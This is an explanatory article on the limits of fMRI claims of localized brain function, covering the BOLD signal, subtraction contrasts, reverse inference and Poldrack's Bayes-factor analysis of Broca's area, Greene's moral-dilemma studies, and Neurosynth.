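# Reverse inference and resolution limits in fMRI claims of localized function

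## What a brain scan measures and what a claim of localized function says

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps activity in the living brain. A person performs a task while lying in a scanner, which produces a new image of the brain every second or two. The images track the oxygen content of the blood, which changes when nearby neurons become more or less active. fMRI has become the main tool for studying the human brain at work because it needs no surgery and usually no injection.

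Neuroscientists use fMRI to assign mental functions to places in the brain, and surgeons use it to plan operations near tissue that a patient needs for speech. Some researchers also reason in the other direction, concluding from activity in a region that the person was, say, in pain or putting thoughts into words. All these uses depend on a long series of steps, and errors can enter at every one. Neurons change their activity, blood flow changes in response, the scanner detects a change in blood oxygen, and a computer assigns that change to small blocks of tissue. A researcher then compares two conditions, tests the difference statistically, colours in a map and names the coloured patch.

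### From neurons to the BOLD signal

Active neurons consume oxygen, which the protein haemoglobin carries to them in red blood cells. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen is weakly magnetic and dims the scanner's image around it. A busy patch of cortex usually looks brighter because the small arteries nearby widen and bring in more fresh blood than the tissue needs, which washes out the deoxygenated haemoglobin. This brightening is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Fox and Raichle measured the surplus in 1986. According to lecture slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH, 2016), they found that the share of oxygen the tissue drew from passing blood fell by 19% during stimulation.

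Changes in the BOLD signal are small. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 volunteers as they solved number puzzles. Where the BOLD signal rose, it typically rose by 0.37%, while blood flow rose by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%. The signal thus depends on the difference between oxygen supply and demand, and is not a direct measure of neuronal firing.

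In each image, a scan gives one BOLD value for each voxel, the smallest volume of tissue it can separate, typically 2 to 3 mm on a side. That value covers a great many neurons, whatever their individual functions.

### From the signal to a map

A voxel's BOLD value means little by itself, so researchers compare the signal between two conditions. The difference is called a contrast. *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping* uses the usual name for this reasoning, "subtraction logic". Researchers subtract the activity during a simpler control task from the activity during the task of interest, and what remains should reflect whatever the control task lacked.

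*Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* (Voets, Ashtari and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple task as an example. A person in the scanner hears words and decides whether each one names something that is both "found in the USA" and "used by humans". Blocks of this task alternate with blocks of a control condition. For every voxel, the analyst estimates the signal in each condition and tests whether the difference is larger than noise alone would be likely to produce. An image contains tens of thousands of voxels, so the analyst also has to correct for the number of tests. The activation map shows the voxels that pass the threshold in colour.

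If the control condition is rest, with the person looking at a fixed point, the map has large patches in the auditory cortex on both sides of the brain. This is as expected, since the person heard words only during the task. The control condition can instead be a second listening task, in which the person hears sequences of tones and decides whether each contains two target tones. The auditory patches then almost vanish, and a large network appears in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes, mostly on the left.

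Both maps use the same words and the same question about them. Subtracting the tone task removes activity due to hearing, along with much of the activity due to the attention, decision-making and button-pressing that the two tasks share. People at rest go on thinking, remembering and talking silently to themselves, so language regions may be nearly as active at rest as during the word task, and subtracting rest then cancels them out. Attending to tones suppresses this mental activity, so the language regions appear when the tone task is the control. A researcher who had used only rest as the control could have wrongly concluded that judging the meaning of words hardly involves the left frontal lobe.

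When the control is an active task, a positive contrast can arise because the task of interest raised the signal or because the control task lowered it more. *The left posterior angular gyrus is engaged by autobiographical recall not object-semantics* describes this problem in a parietal region whose signal often falls below its resting level during tasks. A difference of 0.3% could mean that the task of interest raised the signal by 0.3% and the control left it unchanged, or that the task of interest left it unchanged and the control lowered it by 0.3%. The map is identical in both cases, and only a separate comparison of each task with rest can tell them apart.

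Voets and colleagues point out that the size of an activated area depends heavily on the statistical threshold and other analysis choices, and does not in itself reflect how much the region matters.

The last step is to name the function. In the example, "semantic processing" is a reasonable label for the left-sided network, since judging words requires their meaning and judging tones does not. But the two tasks also differ in speech sounds, retrieval of facts about the world and perhaps difficulty. Researchers pick one of these differences as the label, so the label is their hypothesis about the contrast and not part of what the scanner measures.

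### Four claims in one sentence

A statement such as "this region processes word meaning" can stand for at least four claims:

1. The region is active during the process.
2. The region is selective for the process: it responds more to it than to everything else tested.
3. The region is necessary for the process: without it, the person can no longer perform the process, or performs it badly.
4. The region's activity reveals the process: anyone who sees the region active may conclude that the process was under way.

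A contrast is direct evidence for the first claim only. The auditory cortex is active while people judge words, but subtracting the tone task cancels its response, so it has no preference for words over tones. To support a claim that a region is selective, researchers have to test it against many other conditions, because a single control task can only show a preference over that control. Other conditions might drive the region just as strongly.

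Showing that a region is necessary for a function requires evidence of what happens when the region is disrupted or damaged. Surgeons can apply a weak current to the exposed cortex of an awake patient and watch for errors in speech, and neurologists can study what patients lose after a stroke or an operation. The evidence that Voets and colleagues review does not match activation closely. They associate the pars orbitalis, a part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, with the controlled retrieval of meaning. Stimulating it during surgery most likely has no effect on the patient's behaviour, yet removing it can impair the understanding of sentences. Operations on the supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, often disturb speech, but mostly temporarily, provided that the matching area on the other side can take over. A region can also be necessary for speech without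 being selective for it, for example if it plans mouth movements, which other actions also require.

The first and fourth claims correspond to two directions of reasoning. Forward inference is reasoning from a known mental process to the brain activity it produces. The experimenter sets the task, knows at least roughly what the person is doing, and observes which voxels respond. Reverse inference is reasoning from observed brain activity to the mental process that was engaged. Forward inference concerns P(activity | process), the probability of the activity given the process, and reverse inference concerns P(process | activity). These probabilities can differ greatly. Nearly everyone who judges spoken words will have an active auditory cortex, but an active auditory cortex is poor evidence that someone is judging words, because music, traffic and tones activate it too. Converting one probability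 to the other with Bayes' rule requires the base rate, which is how often the region is active regardless of the task.

Selectivity strengthens a reverse inference but does not guarantee that it is correct. A region may respond twice as strongly to one process as to any other, but if the other processes are far more common, they may still be the reason it is active most of the time. Voets and colleagues call the general difficulty "many-to-one mapping", meaning that several cognitive processes can engage a single region.

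### What a rise in the signal can mean

All of this assumes that a stronger BOLD signal means a region is doing more of its particular job. The physiologist Logothetis (2012) argued in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* that it often need not, because of how the cortex is wired. Even in the layers that receive input from the thalamus, the brain's main relay for the senses, fewer than 10 to 20% of the synapses on the principal cells carry that input. Most of the rest come from other cortical cells, which excite one another strongly while a network of inhibitory cells restrains them. The impulses a region sends elsewhere depend on the balance between excitation and inhibition, while its energy use depends on the total amount of both.

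The signal can therefore rise in several ways without any increase in output. Excitation and inhibition may increase in proportion, which changes the region's sensitivity but leaves its output largely the same. Inhibition alone may also increase, suppressing the output while the incoming activity continues to consume energy. Logothetis cites the cat's lateral superior olive, a hearing centre in the brainstem, where metabolism rose as the cells fired less. He and his colleagues also combined fMRI with electrode recordings in monkeys and found undiminished blood responses even when neurons had stopped firing altogether. Slower electrical signals, which reflect input and local processing, still followed the stimulus in these cases.

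Inhibition can raise or lower the BOLD signal. In the visual cortex of monkeys, decreases in the signal accompanied decreases in neuronal firing. Logothetis attributes the difference to where the inhibition acts. If it cuts off input early, activity falls throughout the local circuit and the signal drops, but if it blocks only the output, the energy-intensive processing of input continues. An fMRI map cannot show which kind of inhibition is present.

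General arousal also contributes to the fMRI signal. Attention, motivation and alertness act on the cortex through chemicals that spread over wide areas and strongly affect blood flow. Logothetis warned that where only a few neurons in a region carry the information for a task, this diffuse effect may dominate the measurement and make the region's role impossible to deduce. A hard task may activate a region more than an easy one simply because it is more arousing. In his view, better scanners will not remove the problem, because it comes from the organization of the brain.

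Agnès Landemard, Matteo Carandini and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in mice, together with local blood volume, as the animals' arousal rose and fell. According to the Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026), they found two populations of neurons throughout the brain, one that fires more with arousal and one that fires less. The total firing rate predicted blood volume poorly. A model that gave each population its own relation to blood volume did much better, and the same relations held across regions and states. Blood volume can therefore be predicted well from the activity of the two populations, but the same blood volume can result from many different mixtures of that activity. The balance between the populations also varies by region. The Transmitter's *Arousal neurons' activity explains brain's blood flow dynamics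 in mice* reports that the thalamus is rich in the first kind and the secondary somatosensory cortex in the second. Reverse inference proper goes from neural activity to mental process, so a researcher who makes one from fMRI must first infer the neural activity from the blood signal. It is still unknown whether the two populations play the same part in people.

### The dispute over oxygen use

Neurons that work harder should use more oxygen, but in December 2025 Epp and colleagues questioned whether the BOLD signal and oxygen use even move in the same direction. They used additional scans to estimate the blood flow in each voxel and the fraction of oxygen that the tissue extracted. Multiplying these two values by the oxygen content of arterial blood gives the rate of oxygen use. They then compared the number puzzles with an easy control task, in which the volunteers saw a row of letters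 and indicated whether the first was a vowel.

Estimated oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to the BOLD signal in about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, including 31% of those whose signal rose and 66% of those whose signal fell. Epp and colleagues proposed that some tissue meets extra demand mainly by extracting more oxygen from the blood, without a large increase in flow. A standard model of the BOLD signal predicts a 1.3% fall in signal if oxygen use rises by 23% and flow by only about 5%. In one set of voxels, the signal rose by 0.32% during a memory task and fell by 0.29% during the number puzzles, but estimated oxygen use rose in both, by 3.5% and 1.7%. A researcher with only the BOLD maps would have reported activation in the first task and deactivation in the second.

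Goltermann, Huth and Büchel (2026), in *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, reanalysed the same data and objected to the original interpretation because of noise in the estimates of oxygen use. These estimates combine several measurements, each with its own error, and vary widely from person to person. Epp and colleagues had classified each voxel by the sign of the group's typical value, without testing whether that value differed reliably from zero. When the true change is small and the estimate is noisy, the sign is often wrong by chance. In an earlier simulation with moderate noise, Huth found opposite signs in about 40% of cases even though the underlying signals agreed perfectly.

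Goltermann and colleagues had complete data for 38 of the 40 volunteers. Classifying by the group average, as the original study had done, they again found opposite signs in roughly 35% of voxels. They then required the change in oxygen use to be statistically significant. Of the 19,190 voxels with a BOLD change, 77.2% failed the test and remained unclassified, 17.4% agreed in direction and 5.4% disagreed. The result depends greatly on whether the signal rose or fell:

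| BOLD change | Oxygen use agrees | Oxygen use opposes | No significant change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Fall | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

Two reviewers, whose reports eLife published with *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, were favourable overall but had reservations. One objected that the reanalysis treats a failure to detect a change as evidence that there was none. A voxel with no significant change in oxygen use may have had too little data to show one, or its oxygen use may have stayed level while the BOLD signal changed, which would itself contradict the textbook account. The other reviewer noted that Goltermann and colleagues had selected voxels by a different statistical method from Epp and colleagues, which might have lowered the number of opposing voxels. They had also calculated the change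 in oxygen use differently, whereas Epp and colleagues seemed to have chosen their calculation to limit the build-up of error. Some of the 77.2% may therefore result from the methods used in the reanalysis.

The objections do more to weaken the claim that BOLD and oxygen use generally agree than to restore the 40% figure. That figure required a reliable sign in every voxel, which the data do not provide. Where the BOLD signal rises, almost all classifiable voxels show agreement. Where it falls, about nine in ten disagree, so the reanalysis does not overturn this part of the original finding, though the finding now rests on far fewer voxels. Epp and colleagues also found almost no average change in oxygen use where the signal fell. A rise in the BOLD signal is still reasonable evidence that a region is using more energy, but there is much less evidence for claims that a region "deactivates"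 during a task.

### Terms for artificial networks

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models, raise similar questions about where functions are located. A network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through layers of arithmetic, each of which computes new numbers from those in earlier layers. Each computed number is called a unit, or artificial neuron. Researchers with access to the network's internals can record every unit exactly, for any input, as often as they like, without the uncertain step of inferring neural activity from blood. To find out whether a layer carries some property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the units' values. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information. To test whether the network uses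 it, researchers perform ablation, in which they switch off some units, often by setting them to zero, and observe what the network can no longer do.

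## How much activity in Broca's area says about language

On 11 November 2007 the *New York Times* printed an opinion column about the brains of 20 undecided voters, ten men and ten women. Its authors included a political scientist, the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni and several people from FKF Applied Research, a company that sold fMRI studies to marketers. The team had scanned the voters as they looked at photographs and videos of US presidential candidates, and inferred their feelings from the regions that became active. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Brain Drain* (2007), photographs of Mitt Romney activated the amygdala, which the team took as a sign of anxiety. Voters who had rated John Edwards poorly showed activity in the insula, which the team took as a sign of disgust. Video of Hillary Clinton activated the anterior cingulate cortex in voters who claimed to dislike her,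 and the team concluded that these voters were torn.

Three days later the newspaper published a letter drafted by Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, and signed by 16 colleagues. Miller reported in *Growing Pains for fMRI* (2008) that they objected that nobody can infer a particular mental state from activity in a particular region. Elizabeth Phelps, one of the signatories, agreed that anxiety engages the amygdala but said that intense smells, sexually arousing images and many other things do too. Iacoboni stood by the column and thought the rebuke hypocritical, because most of his critics drew similar conclusions in their own work. Poldrack admitted that this was true and had said so in print the year before the column appeared.

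### The argument in three steps

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described an "epidemic" of reverse inference in the discussion sections of fMRI papers, his own among them. The reasoning goes like this:

1. In this study, region Z was active during task A.
2. In earlier studies, region Z was active when people were presumably using process X.
3. Therefore task A engages process X.

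In one of his examples, people played an economic game in which they could punish partners who had cheated them. Effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum, a brain structure that often responds to rewards, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team found that the striatum of rats was more active when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

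Reverse inference starts from the premise that if process X is engaged, region Z is active. A researcher who then observes activity in Z and concludes that X was engaged commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Wet grass, similarly, does not prove that it rained, because a sprinkler may have been on. The inference would be valid if Z were active only when X was engaged, but few regions, if any, are that exclusive.

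Reverse inference is logically invalid, but it can still make its conclusion more probable, and Poldrack did not dismiss it. Doctors use the same form of argument when they infer diseases from symptoms. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called it abduction and considered it indispensable to science. The increase in probability depends on the brain region, and Poldrack set out to measure it for Broca's area and language.

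### Bayes' rule and the BrainMap counts

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a process after its supposed sign has appeared:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

The result is the posterior probability. P(process) is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the scan that the task engages the process, and P(activity) is the base rate of activity. Poldrack illustrates the calculation with weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, 30% of days are cloudy, and it never rains without clouds. The probability of rain on a cloudy day is then 1.0 × 0.2 / 0.3, or 0.67.

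To find such numbers for a brain region, Poldrack used BrainMap, a meta-analytic database of activation coordinates and descriptions from many published studies. In September 2005 it held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, each coded by the kind of behaviour studied. He tested whether language use can be inferred from activity in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech. He centred a cube 20 mm wide on a point in the left inferior frontal gyrus that an earlier study had found active when people processed the sounds of words and when they processed their meanings. Then he counted the comparisons that reported activity inside the cube.

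| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube active | 166 | 199 | 365 |
| Cube not active | 703 | 2,154 | 2,857 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 | 3,222 |

The cube was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the activity is if the process is engaged than if it is not:

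Bayes factor = (166 / 869) / (199 / 2,353) = 0.191 / 0.0846 = 2.26, or about 2.3

The Bayes factor is convenient because it turns Bayes' rule into a single multiplication, provided that one works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

If language is as likely as not before the scan, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are 2.26, which is a probability of 2.26 / 3.26, or 0.69. A researcher who infers language from activity in the cube will therefore be wrong about three times in ten. By a convention that goes back to Harold Jeffreys, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong. Clouds in the weather example are stronger evidence, with a factor of 8 for rain, because they appear on every rainy day and on one dry day in eight.

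A prior of 0.5 is also high. Researchers usually resort to reverse inference when the task was not designed to engage the process, and Poldrack expected the prior to be fairly low in such cases. With a prior of 0.1, the odds are 1 to 9. The factor raises them to about 1 to 4, which gives a posterior of 0.20, so language is still improbable even though the activity has doubled its probability. Raising a prior of 0.1 to even odds would take a factor of 9, and raising it to 0.9 would take a factor of 81.

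The prior could instead come from BrainMap itself, where 27% of the comparisons concerned language. Of the 365 comparisons that activated this cube of Broca's area, 166 concerned language, so the posterior is only 45%, even though language comparisons activated the cube at more than twice the rate of other comparisons. A lack of activity is even weaker evidence. The cube was inactive in 81% of language comparisons and 92% of the others, so finding it inactive lowers a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47.

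Phelps's objection to the newspaper column concerns the denominator of the same Bayes factor, the probability that the amygdala is active when nobody is anxious. Smells and arousing images raise that probability because they also activate the amygdala. The column's interpretation of responses to Romney's photographs relied only on the numerator, the probability that the amygdala is active when someone is anxious.

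### Smaller regions, larger factors

Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of other sizes around the same point. The two right-hand columns below show the posterior probabilities that his Bayes factors give for an even prior and a low one.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 | Posterior from a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
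| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

A larger cube includes neighbouring tissue with other functions. More language comparisons will report activity somewhere inside it, but the number of other comparisons that do so grows faster, so the ratio shrinks. A cube containing the whole brain would be active in nearly every comparison of any kind, so its factor would be close to 1.

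Poldrack therefore advised researchers to base reverse inferences on small regions, but the names they commonly use refer to large ones. Many equate Broca's area with the pars triangularis of the left inferior frontal gyrus, which occupies 20,104 cubic millimetres in a standard atlas, about the volume of a cube 27 mm wide. Judging by the neighbouring rows of the table, a region of that size would have a factor of about 2, so a report that Broca's area was active is weaker evidence than the coordinates it was based on.

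The factor of 4.5 is also uncertain. A cube 4 mm wide holds only a handful of voxels, so fewer comparisons fall inside it and chance affects the ratio more. Published coordinates are mostly averages over people whose brains differ, and may not be accurate to 4 mm. Poldrack picked the centre because language tasks activate it, which biases the ratio towards language most when the cube is small. The table shows that selectivity depends on the size of the region, but not that a more careful choice of voxels would make activity in Broca's area a reliable sign of language.

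### What the counts leave out

Sampling error is the smallest problem with the figure of 2.3. If all 3,222 comparisons were independent, the plausible range for the true Bayes factor would be about 1.9 to 2.7. They are not quite independent, because each paper contributed more than four on average. The range should therefore be somewhat wider, but it would still be mostly within Jeffreys's band for weak evidence.

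BrainMap's categories are too broad, which is a more serious problem. BrainMap divided cognition into attention, language, memory, music, reasoning and a few others, and divided language into spelling, sound, meaning, speech and syntax. A researcher who finds unexpected activity in the left frontal lobe may want to know whether people were silently rehearsing words or choosing between two meanings of a word, and counting "language" comparisons cannot settle that. Poldrack thought powerful reverse inference would require a detailed cognitive ontology, an agreed catalogue of mental processes. He suggested that a consortium might build one, as biologists had for genes.

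The codes also describe what a study was about, which may differ from the mental processes its participants used. Someone who has to remember a row of shapes may well name them silently. If BrainMap files that comparison under memory, activity due to language counts as activity without language, and the factor comes out too low. Conversely, many language studies subtract one verbal task from another, which removes any activity the tasks share. This may partly explain why only 19% of language comparisons activated the cube.

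These are faults in forward inference, on which the whole calculation depends. The second step of Poldrack's argument includes the word "presumably" because earlier researchers also had to assume that their tasks engaged the process they had in mind. According to the abstract of the philosopher Adina Roskies's talk *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (UC Irvine, 2025), critics have maligned reverse inference too much and worried about forward inference too little. The BrainMap example supports at least the second point, because measuring how selective a region is for language requires first deciding which tasks involve language.

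Finally, the 8.5% figure depends on what researchers chose to study, because it is an average over all the other topics in BrainMap, weighted by how often each was studied. Suppose that some of those topics activate the cube 20% of the time and the rest 5% of the time. An average of 8.5% then means that a little under a quarter of the comparisons belong to the more active group. If researchers had studied the two groups equally often, the average would have been 12.5% and the Bayes factor 1.5, even though the brain's responses to each topic were the same. Poldrack listed this selection bias among the questions for future research. Larger automated databases such as Neurosynth have since made the counting easier, but they too depend on which studies scientists publish.

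### Greene's moral dilemmas

Several philosophers and neuroscientists have defended reverse inference against the scepticism that followed Poldrack's paper. Their defences are easiest to judge in a case where much depends on the inference. Poldrack and his interviewer, Miller, both used the work of the psychologist Joshua Greene as an example.

Greene studied dilemmas in which a runaway train is about to kill five workmen. In the "switch" version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the train to a siding, where it will kill one man. In the "footbridge" version, the bystander can stop the train only by pushing a very large man in front of it. Both actions kill one person to save five, but people approve of pulling the lever more often than of pushing the man. In 2001, Greene and his colleagues proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes an emotional reaction that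 the thought of pulling the lever does not.

Greene's team scanned people as they judged "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge and "impersonal" ones like the switch. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025), a critique of the theory that grew out of this work, reviews the results. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, which earlier studies had linked to emotion. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in frontal and parietal areas that earlier studies had linked to working memory, which holds information in mind for short periods. The team concluded that moral judgments differ systematically in how much they engage emotion.

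In 2004 the team went further, arguing that a quick emotional reaction against doing harm can compete with a slower, more deliberate process that favours saving the greater number. This became the dual-process theory of moral judgment. The evidence came from hard personal dilemmas, such as whether to kill a crying baby to save a group of townspeople. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer surface of the frontal lobe, was more active when people approved of the killing, which Greene's team took as a sign of abstract reasoning and self-control. The anterior cingulate was more active in hard dilemmas than in easy ones, which they took as a sign of conflict between the two processes.

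Each time, the team inferred the mental process from the region that was active. Poldrack told Miller that some of the "emotional" regions had also appeared in studies of memory and language.

### Comparing two explanations

In 2014, the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed reformulating reverse inference in terms of likelihoods alone, which removes the need for a prior (Calzavarini and Cevolani 2022, *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*). A researcher compares how likely the activity would be under each of two processes that might explain it, rather than asking how probable either process is. If the ratio of the first likelihood to the second is well above 1, the activity favours the first process over the second, even if the region also responds to many other things.

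Comparing language with a specific rival process can make activity in Broca's area much stronger evidence for language. Language activated Poldrack's cube in 19% of comparisons. If the rival activates it in 2%, the Bayes factor is almost 10, up from 2.3 when language is compared with the average of everything else. If the rival also activates it in 19%, the factor is 1 and the activity can't distinguish the two. Del Pinal and Nathan (2013), in *There and up again*, recommended a similar use of brain imaging, to choose between competing accounts of the mechanism behind a mental function. They argued that this can succeed when psychologists have only partly worked out their models, and that it does not require a strong belief in localized functions.

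Under this defence, a researcher can conclude that the activity favours emotion over a named alternative, but not that emotion was engaged, because both explanations may be wrong. Both processes may also be at work if they are not mutually exclusive.

Greene's results have serious alternative explanations. Quinlan and Cohen point out that neuroscientists now discuss his "emotional" regions as parts of the default mode network, a group of regions that tends to be more active when people have no demanding task. In one study they cite, activity in this network tracked how much detail people held in mind, not the emotional tone of the experience. Pushing a man off a bridge is probably easier to picture in detail than pulling a lever. If so, detailed imagination predicts the 2001 results about as well as emotion does, and comparing likelihoods does not strongly favor either explanation.

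The anterior cingulate presents a similar problem. Some researchers hold that it detects errors, but Greene's team rejected this explanation for their own results, arguing that an answer to a moral dilemma cannot be an error. Quinlan and Cohen reply that someone trying to work out what is best for everybody can make mistakes, so checking for them would be useful. Their further claim, that error checking is the more likely interpretation once one accepts that moral reasoning is fallible, seems too strong. Hard dilemmas should produce both more conflict and more checking, so activity should increase whether the region detects conflict or errors. Separating the two explanations would require dilemmas in which conflict is high and errors are unlikely, or the reverse.

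### Keeping to one task

Florian Hutzler defended reverse inference by keeping the prior but calculating the probabilities only from studies of the same task. Researchers know which task people were performing, and most of the things that can activate a region do not occur in that task. Suppose that a region is active in 60% of comparisons in which people read words for their meaning and in 10% of those in which they search the same words for a letter. Among reading tasks, the region's Bayes factor for the processing of meaning is then 6, and its activation by music and arithmetic does not affect that figure.

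The restriction can also weaken the inference. A region that responds to almost any spoken word may distinguish language from other mental activity fairly well and still be useless for telling one kind of listening from another. The inference depends on whether the alternatives that remain within the task also activate the region.

Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis. He noted that his 2006 paper had already made the prior depend on the task. He also noted that he had never used the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", and he regretted its spread through peer reviews. But he objected that Hutzler's defence seldom applies, because researchers rarely base a reverse inference on earlier data from very similar tasks. They almost always resort to it when they do not know what to expect from a task.

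Greene's 2001 study illustrates Poldrack's objection. The team was pioneering the use of brain scans to study moral dilemmas, so it took its evidence about emotion and working memory from other kinds of task. Researchers have since used the dilemmas widely, so one might now try to calculate a Bayes factor from dilemma studies alone. That would require knowing, independently of the scan, which judgments were emotional and which were reasoned.

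According to Quinlan and Cohen, the field does not know which process produces a given moral judgment. Researchers usually label a judgment by the answer: approving of the sacrifice in a dilemma counts as reasoning about consequences, and refusing counts as emotion. These labels are correct only if people use no other way of deciding, each way always leads to the same answer, and nobody makes mistakes. If half the participants approve and half refuse, they might all have answered at random, but the standard reading is that half reasoned and half followed their feelings. The materials are also doubtful. When other researchers showed a set of dilemmas adapted from Greene's to five professional philosophers, the philosophers found that only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones offered a choice between the two moral positions that the theory contrasts. A task-specific Bayes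 factor calculated from such labels would measure how well a region predicts people's answers rather than how well it reveals emotion.

### Suggesting a hypothesis and supporting one

Calzavarini and Cevolani think that participants in the dispute have conflated two kinds of reverse inference. In "strong" reverse inference, a researcher accepts that a cognitive process occurred because it is the best available explanation of the brain activity. In "weak" reverse inference, the researcher uses the activity only to suggest a process worth testing by other means. They think doubts about the strong kind are no reason to give up the weak kind.

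In 2017, Sarah Genon and colleagues used the BrainMap database to examine five parts of the left dorsal premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements. One part was active in tasks where people used long-term memory, imagined objects or scenes, or deceived someone. No category in the database covered all three. Genon's team later speculated that these tasks all rely on the region because it handles sequences in space or time. The counts could not show that this was right, but they revealed a pattern that no single experiment would have.

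Strong reverse inference requires a way to decide which explanation is best, and Calzavarini and Cevolani found no agreement on one. Some neuroscientists compare posterior probabilities and others compare Bayes factors, and the two measures can favor different explanations. For example, a task might have a prior probability of 0.1 for language and 0.9 for attention. Activity with a Bayes factor of 2.3 for language and 0.5 for attention would raise the probability of language to 0.20 and lower that of attention to 0.82. Language then has the higher Bayes factor, but attention is still much more probable. Philosophers also recognize the risk that the chosen explanation is only the best of a bad lot, because nobody has thought of the true one.

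Poldrack acknowledged that Greene's inference was stronger than most because the team had also measured response times. People took longer to call an action appropriate than inappropriate in personal dilemmas, and the opposite was true in impersonal ones. The team attributed the slow approvals to the effort of overcoming an emotional reaction. The Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence can be multiplied. If the brain activity had a factor of 2.3 for emotion, like that of Poldrack's cube for language, and the response times had a factor of 3, the combined factor of about 7 would raise a prior of 0.5 to 0.87.

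Quinlan and Cohen describe a reanalysis in which the response-time pattern came from a few dilemmas where fewer than 5% of participants had approved of the action. Without those dilemmas the pattern disappeared, though participants still tended to take longer over personal dilemmas than impersonal ones. The factor of 3 from the response times therefore falls to 1, which leaves only the brain activity to support the conclusion.

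The 2004 study also found that approval of the sacrifice, which the theory attributes to reasoning, was associated with activity in the posterior cingulate, one of the regions Greene's team had linked to emotion. The team wrote that this did not necessarily undermine their proposal, though it did challenge an "overly simple view" of the division between reason and emotion. They were entitled to revise the view. But if finding activity in an emotional region alongside refusals makes the theory more probable, then by Bayes' rule failing to find that pattern must make it less probable. If the revised theory fits either result equally well, the scan provides no evidence for it.

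The work has been much more useful as a weak inference, because it led to predictions that researchers could test without a scanner. If approval takes deliberate effort, a second task should interfere with it. Greene's group had people judge dilemmas while they watched a stream of digits for the number 5. As predicted, the extra task slowed approvals but not refusals, though people approved just as often. A later study with more than 1,400 participants found that neither a second task nor time pressure changed how often people approved. In another experiment, people gave an immediate answer and then a considered one. They favoured the greater number both times in about 74% of cases, and switched from refusal to approval in only 11%, so most approvals did not need slow reasoning to correct a first reaction.

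Quinlan and Cohen conclude from this record that the evidence does not support the dual-process theory and that the theory is too vague to refute. These conclusions fit together less well than Quinlan and Cohen suggest, since a prediction that fails in a large experiment can clearly be refuted. Their complaint about vagueness is fairer when applied to the general theory, whose supporters can always say that a given experiment failed to arouse the emotional process.

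Patients with brain damage provide evidence of whether a region is necessary for a function. Six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, approved of sacrifices such as pushing the man more often than healthy people did. Some critics thought the damage included tissue that Greene had assigned to reasoning. If so, the patients should have approved less often. Greene answered that the damage had weakened their emotional reaction, so they had less to overcome. Quinlan and Cohen treat this as an after-the-fact excuse, but the 2001 study had already linked nearby medial prefrontal tissue to emotion, and the patients answered as one would expect if that link was right.

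## Whether the anterior cingulate is selective for pain

Greene's team took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of conflict between two mental processes, and the newspaper columnists took it as a sign that voters were torn. Other researchers have linked the upper part of this region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), to working memory, self-control, emotion and consciousness. *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain* (Lieberman and Eisenberger, 2015) argued that pain describes the dACC's function better than any of these. Its evidence came from Neurosynth, an automated meta-analytic database of thousands of published fMRI studies. Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, replied the same month that the database did not support this conclusion.

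### How Neurosynth makes its maps

BrainMap relies on people to read each paper and code what it was about. Neurosynth leaves both the reading and the coding to software. Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*, described the procedure:

1. The software retrieves the full text of each paper and records the terms, such as "pain" or "working memory", that occur more than once in every 1,000 words.
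2. It extracts activation coordinates from the paper's tables. Each coordinate consists of three numbers that give a position in millimetres in a standard brain.
3. For any chosen term, it divides the studies into those that use the term often and those that do not.
4. For every voxel, it works out how often the studies in each group report activity there.
5. It produces a forward map, which gives P(activity | term), and a reverse map, which gives P(term | activity).

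The first version of Neurosynth held 100,953 coordinates from 3,489 studies. Yarkoni and his colleagues compared a sample with coordinates that people had entered by hand, and found that the software had captured 84% of them and added few false ones. The software did not distinguish increases in activity from decreases, but papers report relatively few decreases.

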